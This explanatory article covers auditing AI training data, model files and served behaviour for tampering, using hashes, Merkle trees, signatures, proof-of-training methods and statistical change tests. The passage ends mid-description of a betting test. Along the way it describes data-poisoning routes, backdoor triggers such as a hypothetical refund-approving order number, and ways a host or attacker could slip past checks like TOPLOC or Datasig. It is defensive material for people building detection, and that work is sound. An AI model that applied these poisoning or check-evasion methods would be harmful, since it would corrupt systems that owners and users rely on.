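# Auditing datasets and model behaviour over time to detect tampering

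## What is audited, and what counts as an unexpected change

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to predict text. Training sets the weights automatically from examples, so someone who deliberately alters the model's behaviour may leave no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to training data, model weights, instructions or serving software. One defence is to record a state of the system that its owners trust, called the reference version, and check at intervals whether the present state still matches it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the aim as systems "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. Most changes to AI systems are open and authorised, and auditors spend much of their effort ruling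 these out.

An imaginary furniture retailer has a customer-service assistant. The retailer starts from a general-purpose model that another company developed, retrains it every month on recent customer conversations, and runs it on servers rented from a hosting provider. One month the assistant begins recommending a particular brand of extended warranty to customers who never asked about warranties. Somebody may have tampered with it, or the marketing department may have signed a contract without telling anyone.

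### From collected data to a served answer

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a general-purpose model learns to predict the next token in text from the web. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of text that models process and produce. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text.

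Anyone who can publish on the web can reach that stage. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker may buy a domain on such a list and put new content behind the old address. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an attack that relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, which then preserves the edit even if volunteers soon revert it. Both attacks are forms of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider cannot be sure the text will survive the developer's filters or enter the training run at all. An insider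 who edits the developer's own copy faces less of this uncertainty, and the NSA tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a task by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The retailer does this each month. Banerjee and Aarne judge that poisoning at this stage mostly takes inside access, because the data is mostly private. They also think it is more likely to succeed, since an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and since companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text. They make an exception for companies that learn from their users, where outsiders can coax a model into the answers they want, reward those answers with a "thumbs up", and gradually shift its behaviour without breaking into anything. This exception closely fits the retailer,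 because customers write half of every conversation it trains on.

Poisoning can leave a model's everyday behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. A language model's trigger can be a word or phrase. The retailer's assistant might behave correctly until a customer types a specific, unusual order number, and then approve any refund.

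Few companies build everything themselves, so tampering can also come from suppliers. A malicious supplier can offer a pre-trained model containing a backdoor, and NIST reports that researchers have built backdoors that persist after the customer fine-tunes the model or gives it extra safety training. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter (a small add-on to a model) can change behaviour without changing the base weights. A manipulated tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, can alter how the model receives dangerous strings, and a model repository can contain code that runs as soon as the customer loads the model.

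After training, the weights are stored until someone copies them to a server. An intruder or insider could damage them in storage, but Banerjee and Aarne consider crude damage fairly easy to spot, because developers save copies throughout training and record the error rate of each, and random noise in the weights raises that rate sharply. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and swapping it for the legitimate file. To catch this, they prefer hashes and signatures, which detect any change to a file.

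The last stage is the endpoint, one model as served by one provider over the internet. Here the operator adds a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the user's input ("You are a helpful assistant for a furniture shop..."). Many systems also fetch documents when they answer, such as the retailer's current returns policy. Changing the prompt or the documents changes the answers without altering the model's weights. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, lists insiders at the cloud provider or the developer among the attackers at this stage. These insiders alter configuration files, model parameters or the model itself.

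By now the developer, the retailer and the host have all handled the retailer's assistant, so an auditor at any one of them holds only part of the record. NIST notes that this division of labour is common.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's text output. Grey-box access also shows output probabilities, usually as log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities on request.

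Sources use these terms differently. NIST uses grey-box for everything between minimal and full knowledge of a system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for an investigator who has logs, system prompts and retrieved documents but no weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) has a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how developers built and deployed a system. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically covers weights, training procedure and source code but not the training data. An auditor without the training data can establish that the weights have changed since last month but cannot look for any poisoned examples that caused the change.

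### Inspecting one version, or comparing two

An inspector who examines a single version of a model or dataset needs some idea of what a problem would look like, such as toxic answers, suspicious training records or a response to a known trigger. An auditor who compares versions over time needs a reference version instead, and checks whether the present version differs from it and whether anyone with authority approved the difference. Comparison can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The retailer has no test for unwanted warranty advice, but it could notice that answers about sofas have changed since May.

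*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties who want such a comparison. One is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after it has passed its safety evaluations and wants to know about drastic changes, particularly in areas the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. The other is a regulator who has certified a model, can access it only over the internet, and wants to know whether the public is still getting the model it certified.

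The regulator and the company will not agree on what counts as a change. Richter and colleagues score every answer between 0 and 1 for some trait, such as toxicity, and compare the distributions of scores from the two versions. Their test raises an alarm only when the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. The regulator might set it at zero, while the company, which expects some movement, would set it higher. Chauvin and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which two endpoints count as the same only if they give the same distribution of responses to every possible prompt. Comparing files is stricter still, because a single altered bit counts as a difference whether or not it affects any answer. Each definition misses something or flags too much. For example, a toxicity score would not change if the retailer's assistant began politely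 selling warranties.

All of these comparisons can reveal only changes made after somebody recorded the reference. Suppose the retailer's supplier had planted the refund backdoor before the retailer downloaded the model in January, and the retailer recorded that model as its reference. Every check on the stored file would correctly confirm that the poisoned file was intact. Behavioural tests would find no difference either, since the old and new versions would respond to the trigger in the same way. If the supplier later removed the backdoor without telling the retailer, the checks would flag the repair as an unexpected change. To address this, the NSA advises organisations to verify a dataset as far as they can before taking it in, sign it at that point, and ask model developers to certify that their training data contained nothing they knew to be compromised. This helps against known problems,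 but it helps less with data crawled from the open web because, as the agencies concede, there is no original curated copy to compare against.

A company that retrains monthly will be tempted to compare each version only with the previous one, because older versions soon look out of date. An attacker who works through user feedback could then keep each month's change below the tolerance and still move the model a long way in a year. Comparing each version with an old, well-tested reference as well helps detect this gradual change, but it also raises more alarms about legitimate changes that have accumulated since.

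### Innocent causes of change

Datasets change even when nobody attacks them. Site owners edit pages, take them down or let their domains lapse, so a second crawl of the same addresses returns different text and some dead links. The NSA observes that there is no realistic limit to how much a web page may change between versions, so no amount of change is suspicious by itself. The questions users ask a deployed system also shift. This is known as data drift, and the agencies describe it as natural and expected. It can have ordinary causes, such as an upstream data supplier switching from miles to kilometres. Each month the retailer trains on new conversations and produces new weights, so the file never matches last month's. The retailer can instead check whether the approved data and settings account for the new file.

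The way a model is served can also change its behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers replace hardware and inference software, modify models to block newly discovered abuses, and may switch to lighter models at busy times. Some may also quietly introduce quantisation, which means storing weights at lower precision, to save money. Software bugs and botched updates can change behaviour too. Even when nobody has changed an endpoint, its outputs vary, because most systems pick each token partly at random and the underlying log probabilities depend slightly on the server's other requests and the chip it uses. Any test of behaviour has to allow for this non-determinism or it will constantly raise false alarms.

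The NSA offers a rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to look at first, but it is weak evidence of whether an attack has occurred, because the feedback attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe is gradual by design, and a provider that moves a model to new chips over a weekend produces an abrupt change without any attack.

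### Three claims and the evidence for each

An audit may support the claim that something changed, that a particular thing changed, or that the change was tampering. Reports of detected tampering often have evidence only that something changed.

To show that something changed, an auditor needs a trustworthy reference and a difference too large for ordinary variation to explain. Black-box access can be enough. The retailer could show a change by asking the May and June versions the same few hundred questions.

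To show what changed, an auditor needs records from each stage: which examples entered the training set, which weights the host loaded, which system prompt and documents were in force, and which software ran underneath. The auditor can then swap components back one at a time, for example by running the June weights with the May prompt, until the old behaviour returns. Without internal access, an auditor can occasionally get a hint from the pattern of a change. On one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the displayed tokens change while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggested a superficial alteration to the tokenizer. But their method generally cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details. Some evidence, such as the exact text in the model's context when it gave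 a strange answer, may be gone seconds later, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most perishable material first.

They describe an invented case much like the retailer's, in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, malicious instructions hidden in an input, a model update, or weak controls on the tool that executes transactions. The firm can match its logs against its prompts and documents and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model itself. The model's provider can test whether the fine-tuning data is the cause. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and has to reason from a substitute model, so its conclusion deserves much less confidence. What each party can conclude about the same event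 therefore depends on which records it holds. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but nobody has run the case as an experiment.

Tampering is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is a claim about people. An auditor must show that the change was unauthorised, which can be checked only against a record of approvals, and that it was deliberate, which takes access logs, account histories and usually an interview. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The explanations given were rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, and no test of the chatbot's answers could have told these causes apart. Suppose the retailer finds that its weights and system prompt match the approved versions, and that the warranty advice comes from a help page which was edited from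 a contractor's account on 9 June with no approval on file. The retailer now knows what changed and that nobody authorised it, but it will have to find out from the contractor whether they took money from the warranty company or pasted a paragraph into the wrong page.

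## Exact comparison of data and model files

The strictest way to compare a dataset or model with its reference version is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. It is collision resistant, which means that nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. An attacker therefore cannot practically make an altered file that has the same hash as the original. If the hashes match, the auditor can treat the files as identical without statistical tests.

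### From single records to a signed root

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to detect tampering with the customer conversations it trains on. It hashes each conversation and lists the hashes beside the conversations' identifiers in a file called a manifest. A month later it hashes everything again and compares the two lists. A missing line means someone deleted a conversation, an extra line means someone added one, and a changed hash means someone edited one. The retailer has to hash the conversations themselves, because a hash of a list of web links would still match after someone changed the linked pages.

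In a manifest of a billion records, the hashes alone take up 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree condenses these hashes into a single hash, called the root, by combining them in pairs. With eight conversations, the retailer starts from eight hashes, H1 to H8. It joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H12, then does the same with the other pairs. It combines the four resulting hashes into two in the same way, and those two into the root.

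Suppose someone edits conversation 6 so that the assistant promises a five-year guarantee instead of a two-year one. The retailer rebuilds the tree from the current records and compares it with the stored one.

| Level | Hashes | Changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Root | H12345678 | H12345678 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H5678 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H56 |
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H6 |

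Four of the fifteen hashes have changed. To find the altered conversation, the retailer compares the two trees from the root down. The roots differ, so something has changed. H1234 still matches, so the first four conversations are unchanged, but H5678 does not. Below H5678, H78 matches and H56 does not. H5 matches and H6 does not, so only conversation 6 was edited. The search took seven comparisons. In a tree over a billion records it would take about 61, because each doubling of the dataset adds only one level. The retailer still has to read and hash every record to build the present tree, so this method reduces only the number of comparisons.

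An attacker who can edit the records can probably edit the stored tree as well, so the retailer signs the root with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker can compute a new root for the altered records but cannot sign it. The signature covers the whole dataset because any change to a record or to the list of hashes changes the root.

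A valid signature shows that the key holder approved exactly these records, but not that the records were sound. Conversations poisoned before signing will pass every later signature check. An older version of the dataset will also pass if somebody restores it, because its signature is still valid. The auditor therefore also needs a record of which version should be in use.

A Merkle tree depends on the order of the records. If the retailer inserts one conversation at the front, the others all shift and almost every hash above the bottom row changes. Training pipelines make this problem worse because they usually shuffle their data and often mix records from several suppliers. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses a lattice hash instead, which adds the records' hashes together as numbers. The total is the same in any order, and the owner can add or remove a record by adding or subtracting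 its hash. The software keeps a running total for each supplier as records enter training, then compares the totals with those the suppliers signed. However, a wrong total does not show which record is wrong.

Auditors short of time may prefer to check a random sample of records. If m of N records have been altered, a sample of s records misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − m/N)^s, so auditors need about 3N/m checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is 30,000 checks if a hundred records in a million were altered, and nearly the whole dataset if only one was. Sampling is therefore much better at finding widespread damage than a small, careful poisoning.

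### Signatures on model files

A model release usually consists of several large files, which publishers can now sign using a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher lists every file and its hash in a manifest, including the configuration files and the tokenizer, and signs the whole manifest once. Verification therefore fails if someone alters the tokenizer, just as it does if they alter the weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

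Anyone checking a signature also needs to know whose key made it. Publishers can use their own certificates, plain keys, or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With Sigstore, signers prove their identity by logging in to an account, and the system records the identity and signature in a public log. The log helps publishers notice unauthorised signatures made in their name.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model: when it reaches a public repository, when a company picks it for an application, and when a developer builds another model from it. They name dataset signatures as the next step, followed by signed metadata of the kind the Coalition for Secure AI proposes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

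Publishers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted signature checks. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* extends the format to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. HiddenLayer, a security company that co-leads the signing project, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that signatures still had to be checked manually when a server downloaded a model. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but customers have to check the signatures themselves.

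Slow hashing may be part of the reason. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model with 520 billion weights would take over two hours. Their software hashes the weights on the graphics processor that will run the model, and their best version was between 11 and 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function. It can also hash each layer separately, so after fine-tuning that was supposed to leave most layers alone, an auditor can check whether those layers changed. They tested only small models, the largest being GPT2-XL.

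### When honest copies differ

Many people who run models on their own computers load a quantised (lower-precision) copy, usually made by a third party, rather than the file the developer signed. The developer's signature does not cover this copy. The third party can sign it, but that only shows who made it, not whether they tampered with it. To check that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare hashes.

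Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often outsiders could repeat the conversion that produced a quantised model. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantised format on Hugging Face, the largest public model host, excluding two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148, so the main gap was in the description of the software and machine used.

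Honest conversions of the same model can produce different files. Liu and Tsai converted the same weights on two types of computer with default settings, and three of the four formats came out with different bytes. The cause was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. When they fixed the setting, all four formats matched, with no measurable loss of quality in the one format they scored. They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only what the publisher had disclosed, and seven once they also supplied the compiler setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model. The hash mismatches caused by these two undocumented details would at first have looked like tampering.

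If an auditor accepts small differences instead of requiring an exact match, an attacker can tamper within the accepted range. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights was indistinguishable from honest variation, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit to one part of the model. They conclude that verification should rely on exact reproduction. However, exact reproduction does not detect malicious source weights, because converting them honestly produces an identical malicious copy.

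Datasets have a similar problem, because most of them are supposed to grow. A single hash of the retailer's dataset changes every month, even when nothing is wrong. A manifest shows which records changed, but comparing two organisations' manifests means exchanging a hash for every record. *Datasig*, a prototype tool from the security company Trail of Bits, instead produces a small fingerprint of each dataset, which two parties can use to estimate how much their datasets overlap. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

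Datasig estimates the overlap between two datasets with a method called MinHash. For each dataset, it hashes every data point, puts the hashes through 400 different scrambling functions, and keeps the smallest result from each function. These 400 results form the dataset's fingerprint. Each function in effect puts the data points of both datasets into a single random order. If the first point in that order belongs to both datasets, the two fingerprints agree in that position, and otherwise they differ. The share of positions that agree is an estimate of the overlap. With 400 positions the error is about 5%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of positions, so halving it takes four times as many positions.

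Trail of Bits tested the tool on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The fingerprints of the full training set and half of it gave an estimated overlap of 52.5%, when the true overlap was 50%. For another pair of datasets, the estimate was 13% and the true overlap was 14.28%. This is accurate enough to detect that a supplier has delivered a substantially different dataset.

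Datasig is not accurate enough to detect poisoning. If an attacker replaces 100 records in a million, the overlap is still 99.98%, and there is roughly a 92% chance that all 400 positions agree, making the fingerprints identical. An attacker who knows the scrambling functions could improve these odds by testing each poisoned record in advance and discarding any that would change the fingerprint. The retailer could use Datasig to check that it received roughly the right dataset, but would need the manifest to check that nobody had altered it.

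### Linking a model to its training data

The retailer may have a signed dataset and a signed model without knowing whether the model was trained on that dataset. A dishonest engineer could sign a clean dataset, train on a poisoned one, and sign the resulting model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights a proof-of-training-data.

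"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" proposes two main checks. In the first, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the starting number for the random choices made in training. This makes it harder to pick a seed afterwards that fits a false account. The second relies on models temporarily overfitting to examples they have just seen. A copy of the model saved partway through training should predict recent examples unusually well, so a verifier can test whether a declared example was really used. The paper reports that its procedures caught every attack then known from earlier work on proving that training took place.

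Such methods usually need the training data, the code, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model. Verifiers may also have to repeat parts of the training. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) consider this too expensive for language models and say that the method of Choi and colleagues fails to detect backdoors, though they were proposing a rival method. Theirs, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks individual steps during training.

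The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights. The trainer performs one step, updating the model on one batch of examples, and gives the auditor the new weights and a declaration of the batch and settings. The auditor repeats the step with the declared batch but updates only the last layer or last few layers, which takes less computation. If the trainer was honest, the two versions of those layers should be nearly identical. The auditor measures the distance between them and rejects the step if the distance exceeds a threshold based on the variation among the auditor's own repeated runs.

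Seddik and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, with a trainer who secretly poisoned part of a batch and declared it clean. Checking the last layer alone was up to three times faster than the training step. For three of the models, this check detected the poisoning when it affected 10% of a batch. For the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, it did so only when half the batch was poisoned. Yet poisoning 10% of the batch affected this model most, making it refuse 56% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The auditor also noticed when the trainer added one to three undeclared poisoned steps.

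The method needs a cooperative trainer and identical hardware on both sides. It also does not suit fine-tuning through a small adapter, a common practice, because that leaves the checked layers unchanged. Nobody has yet shown that it works on large models or in pre-training. It verifies only that the trainer used the declared batch. If poisoned conversations are already in the retailer's signed dataset, the trainer and the auditor will both train on them and get the same result.

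Dataset owners can also gather evidence without the trainer's help, by planting marks in their data before they publish it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) choose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. They then add other passages of gibberish to the dataset, crafted so that training on them pushes a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. A model trained on the dataset should then tend to give the secret response to the secret prompt, even though neither appears in the data.

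To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's top few predictions. Because the response is random, the owner can calculate the probability of getting that many hits by chance. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a given token has a 20 in 49,136 chance (about 0.04%) of being in the top 20, so several hits in a row are very unlikely to be coincidence. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, where marks made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, the probability of so good a result by chance was about 10^-55. The corresponding probability was 0.025 for an established method that looks for signs of memorised text in 1,000 ordinary training samples.

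The marks survived further fine-tuning on clean data and did not noticeably harm the models' test scores, but they worked less well on smaller models. In one set of tests, all the response tokens reached the top 20 predictions in the 1.4-billion-weight model, compared with 20% of them in a model with 135 million weights. The calculation holds only if the owner knows which tokenizer the model uses. The owner also needs to see the model's top predictions, and cannot protect a dataset that is already public. A trainer can remove the marks with an ordinary filter for low-quality text, so a model that shows no sign of them may still have been trained on the dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues got the same results when they moved the marks into a different dataset, so a positive test shows that the model trained on the marks, but not that it trained on everything published with them.

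### Linking an answer to a model

The retailer rents its servers, so it also wants to know that the host is running the weights the retailer supplied. The host could save money by running a cheaper model, or add its own instruction to the system prompt. The retailer cannot rely on comparing hashes of the host's answers with hashes of answers from its own copy, because rounding differences between processors can change the text.

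*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the numbers inside the model and allowing for some error. As the host generates an answer, it records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The host compresses them into a 258-byte record, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the layer in full. The retailer then runs the same prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether the large values agree. This is much quicker than generating the answer, because the retailer already has all the tokens and can process them in one pass instead of one at a time.

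Each value is stored as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the digits differ too much. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different processors and software, at most 28 exponents disagreed. At least 125 disagreed when they swapped in another model, and at least 95 when they added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement. A short instruction to praise tacos produced 67 disagreements, which is still above the limit.

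The researchers report no errors in either direction, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the error figures from some of these same tests, so performance on unfamiliar hardware could be worse. They also acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and very small changes to the prompt are harder to detect, and that the margin for some kinds of quantisation is thin. A more serious weakness is that a host could charge the retailer for the large model it declared but write the answer with a smaller, cheaper one, then run the finished text once through the declared model to produce a valid record.

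The host does little extra work, about a quarter of a millisecond per token. The retailer does not have to check every answer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used the method to check text generated on strangers' computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. The project could check random batches, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work. The strangers did not know which batches it would check, so they had reason to be honest about all of them.

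TOPLOC works for the retailer because the retailer has its own copy of the weights, which a customer of a proprietary model lacks. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle help that customer, because they let a provider prove mathematically that it carried out a particular computation without revealing the weights, but they are very slow. Ong and colleagues report that one such system takes 986 seconds per computation for a model with 13 billion weights, or about 23 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. They were promoting a faster alternative, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave the customer waiting more than five hours. The provider also has to rewrite the model in a restricted mathematical form and give up the software that normally makes it fast.

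Both methods require the provider to produce the evidence while generating the answer. If the provider declines, the customer has to judge from the answers alone whether the model has changed.

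## The statistics of detecting a change in behaviour

A customer who sees only a model's answers learns little by comparing them one at a time. If the retailer asks its assistant twice which sofa suits a small flat, an unchanged model will probably give two different replies. Some hosts let customers turn off the random choice of tokens, so that the model always produces the most probable one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object that comparing answers produced this way checks only the most probable answer, while users usually receive sampled ones. If the assistant went from recommending the extended warranty in 2% of its answers to 20%, its most probable answer would still leave the warranty out, so the check would miss the change.

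Each version of the model has a probability distribution over possible answers. The auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer appears in a limited sample from each version, and decide whether the distributions differ.

### Comparing two samples

Suppose the retailer asks the assistant 25 questions ten times each in May and again in June, which gives two samples of 250 answers. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution. The auditor calculates a number that tends to be large when the samples differ, then works out the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. If the p-value is below a limit fixed in advance, often 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change.

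The limit sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there was none. Detection power is how often the test reports a change that did occur. It depends on the size of the change, the number of answers and the choice of measurement. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5% is useless, because the auditor could do as well by reporting a change at random 5% of the time.

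Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers to the same question are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the model has not changed, a May answer should resemble a June answer about as much as it resembles another May answer. Their measurement, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

MMD = (average similarity within May) + (average similarity within June) − 2 × (average similarity between May and June)

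If, on average, two May answers match at 9 positions, two June answers match at 9, and a May answer matches a June answer at 8, the result is 9 + 9 − 2 × 8 = 2.

The retailer can use a permutation test to check whether an MMD of 2 is unusually large. It mixes the May and June answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD. If nothing changed between May and June, the labels are arbitrary, and the MMD of the real split should be typical of the random ones. Suppose the retailer does this 999 times and 12 of the random splits have an MMD of 2 or more. Counting the real split too, the p-value is 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%, and the retailer reports a change. The test suits text well because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

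This test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text), using 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each version. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. Training on one subject measurably changed the answers on another, which is encouraging for an auditor who cannot guess which subject an attacker has targeted.

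Other researchers had less success with the same test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is chance level. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software, and concludes that such tests cannot be fully trusted. New serving software alone can make the null hypothesis false, so an alarm it triggers correctly indicates a change but is not evidence of substitution.

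### Testing every hour

A 5% false alarm rate may be acceptable for a single comparison. But an auditor who runs one every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year and can expect about 438 false alarms on one endpoint, even if nobody changes it. The chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.95^24, or about 29%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Each hourly test then has a limit of about 0.0000057, and the chance of any false alarm in the year stays below 5%. But each test needs far stronger evidence, so it misses more of the smaller changes. It also needs far more computation, because a permutation test cannot produce a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of splits. The retailer would have to reshuffle its answers at least 175,000 times every hour.

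The same problem arises when an auditor keeps adding data to one test and checks the result after each addition. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common way of monitoring AI products, in which a standard test with a 5% limit is rerun on the most recent data after each new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 60 runs that did contain a change, 16 alarms came before the change.

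Factory engineers developed control charts to detect changes like these long before AI companies faced the problem. The simplest chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits, which works for large, sudden faults. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is better at finding small, lasting faults because it keeps a running total of the measurements' deviations from the target.

Suppose the assistant normally mentions warranties in 4 of every 100 answers, and the retailer wants to detect a lasting rise to 6. Each day, the retailer counts how many of 100 answers mention warranties, subtracts 5 (the midpoint between 4 and 6), and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the retailer resets it to zero so that a long run of low counts can't offset a later rise. The retailer raises an alarm when the total reaches 8.

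| Day | Mentions in 100 answers | Mentions minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The alarm comes on the fifth day. A chart that tested each day separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations above the average, would have raised an alarm only on a day with about 10 mentions, so it would have raised none that week.

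*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) describes a more general version, in which each observation adds the logarithm of a ratio, the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. To calculate this, the auditor has to know what the change will look like, and someone watching for tampering rarely does. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that a narrow measurement finds the expected change quickly but may miss any other, while a broad one covers more kinds of change but is less sensitive to each.

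Users of control charts usually describe false alarms by the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. The hourly test above has an average run length of 20 hours. If the retailer will tolerate one false alarm a year, it needs an average run length of 8,760 hours. Raising the alarm threshold increases the average run length but also delays the detection of a real change.

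### Betting that the model has changed

Some newer tests let the auditor look at the results after every observation and stop at any time, without increasing the false alarm rate. Statisticians call these tests anytime-valid and explain them with an imaginary gambler, who starts with a fortune of 1 and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. The rules ensure that no strategy makes money on average if the model is the same, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α if nothing has changed. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor therefore raises the alarm when the fortune reaches 20.

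The test of Richter and colleagues, which scores answers for a trait such as toxicity, works this way. The auditor begins with a wealth of W₀ = 1 and repeats the following steps:

1. Put the same prompt to the reference model and the present model, and score both answers between 0 and 1. Call the scores b (reference) and b′ (present). These are the behaviour scores.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, which the auditor has trained on the scores from earlier batches. Its output always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Training pushes it to be high for scores typical of the reference model and low for scores typical of the present one.
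3. Calculate (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. For a batch of prompts, multiply these numbers together. The product is the betting score, Sₜ.
4. Multiply the wealth by the betting score: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next batch.

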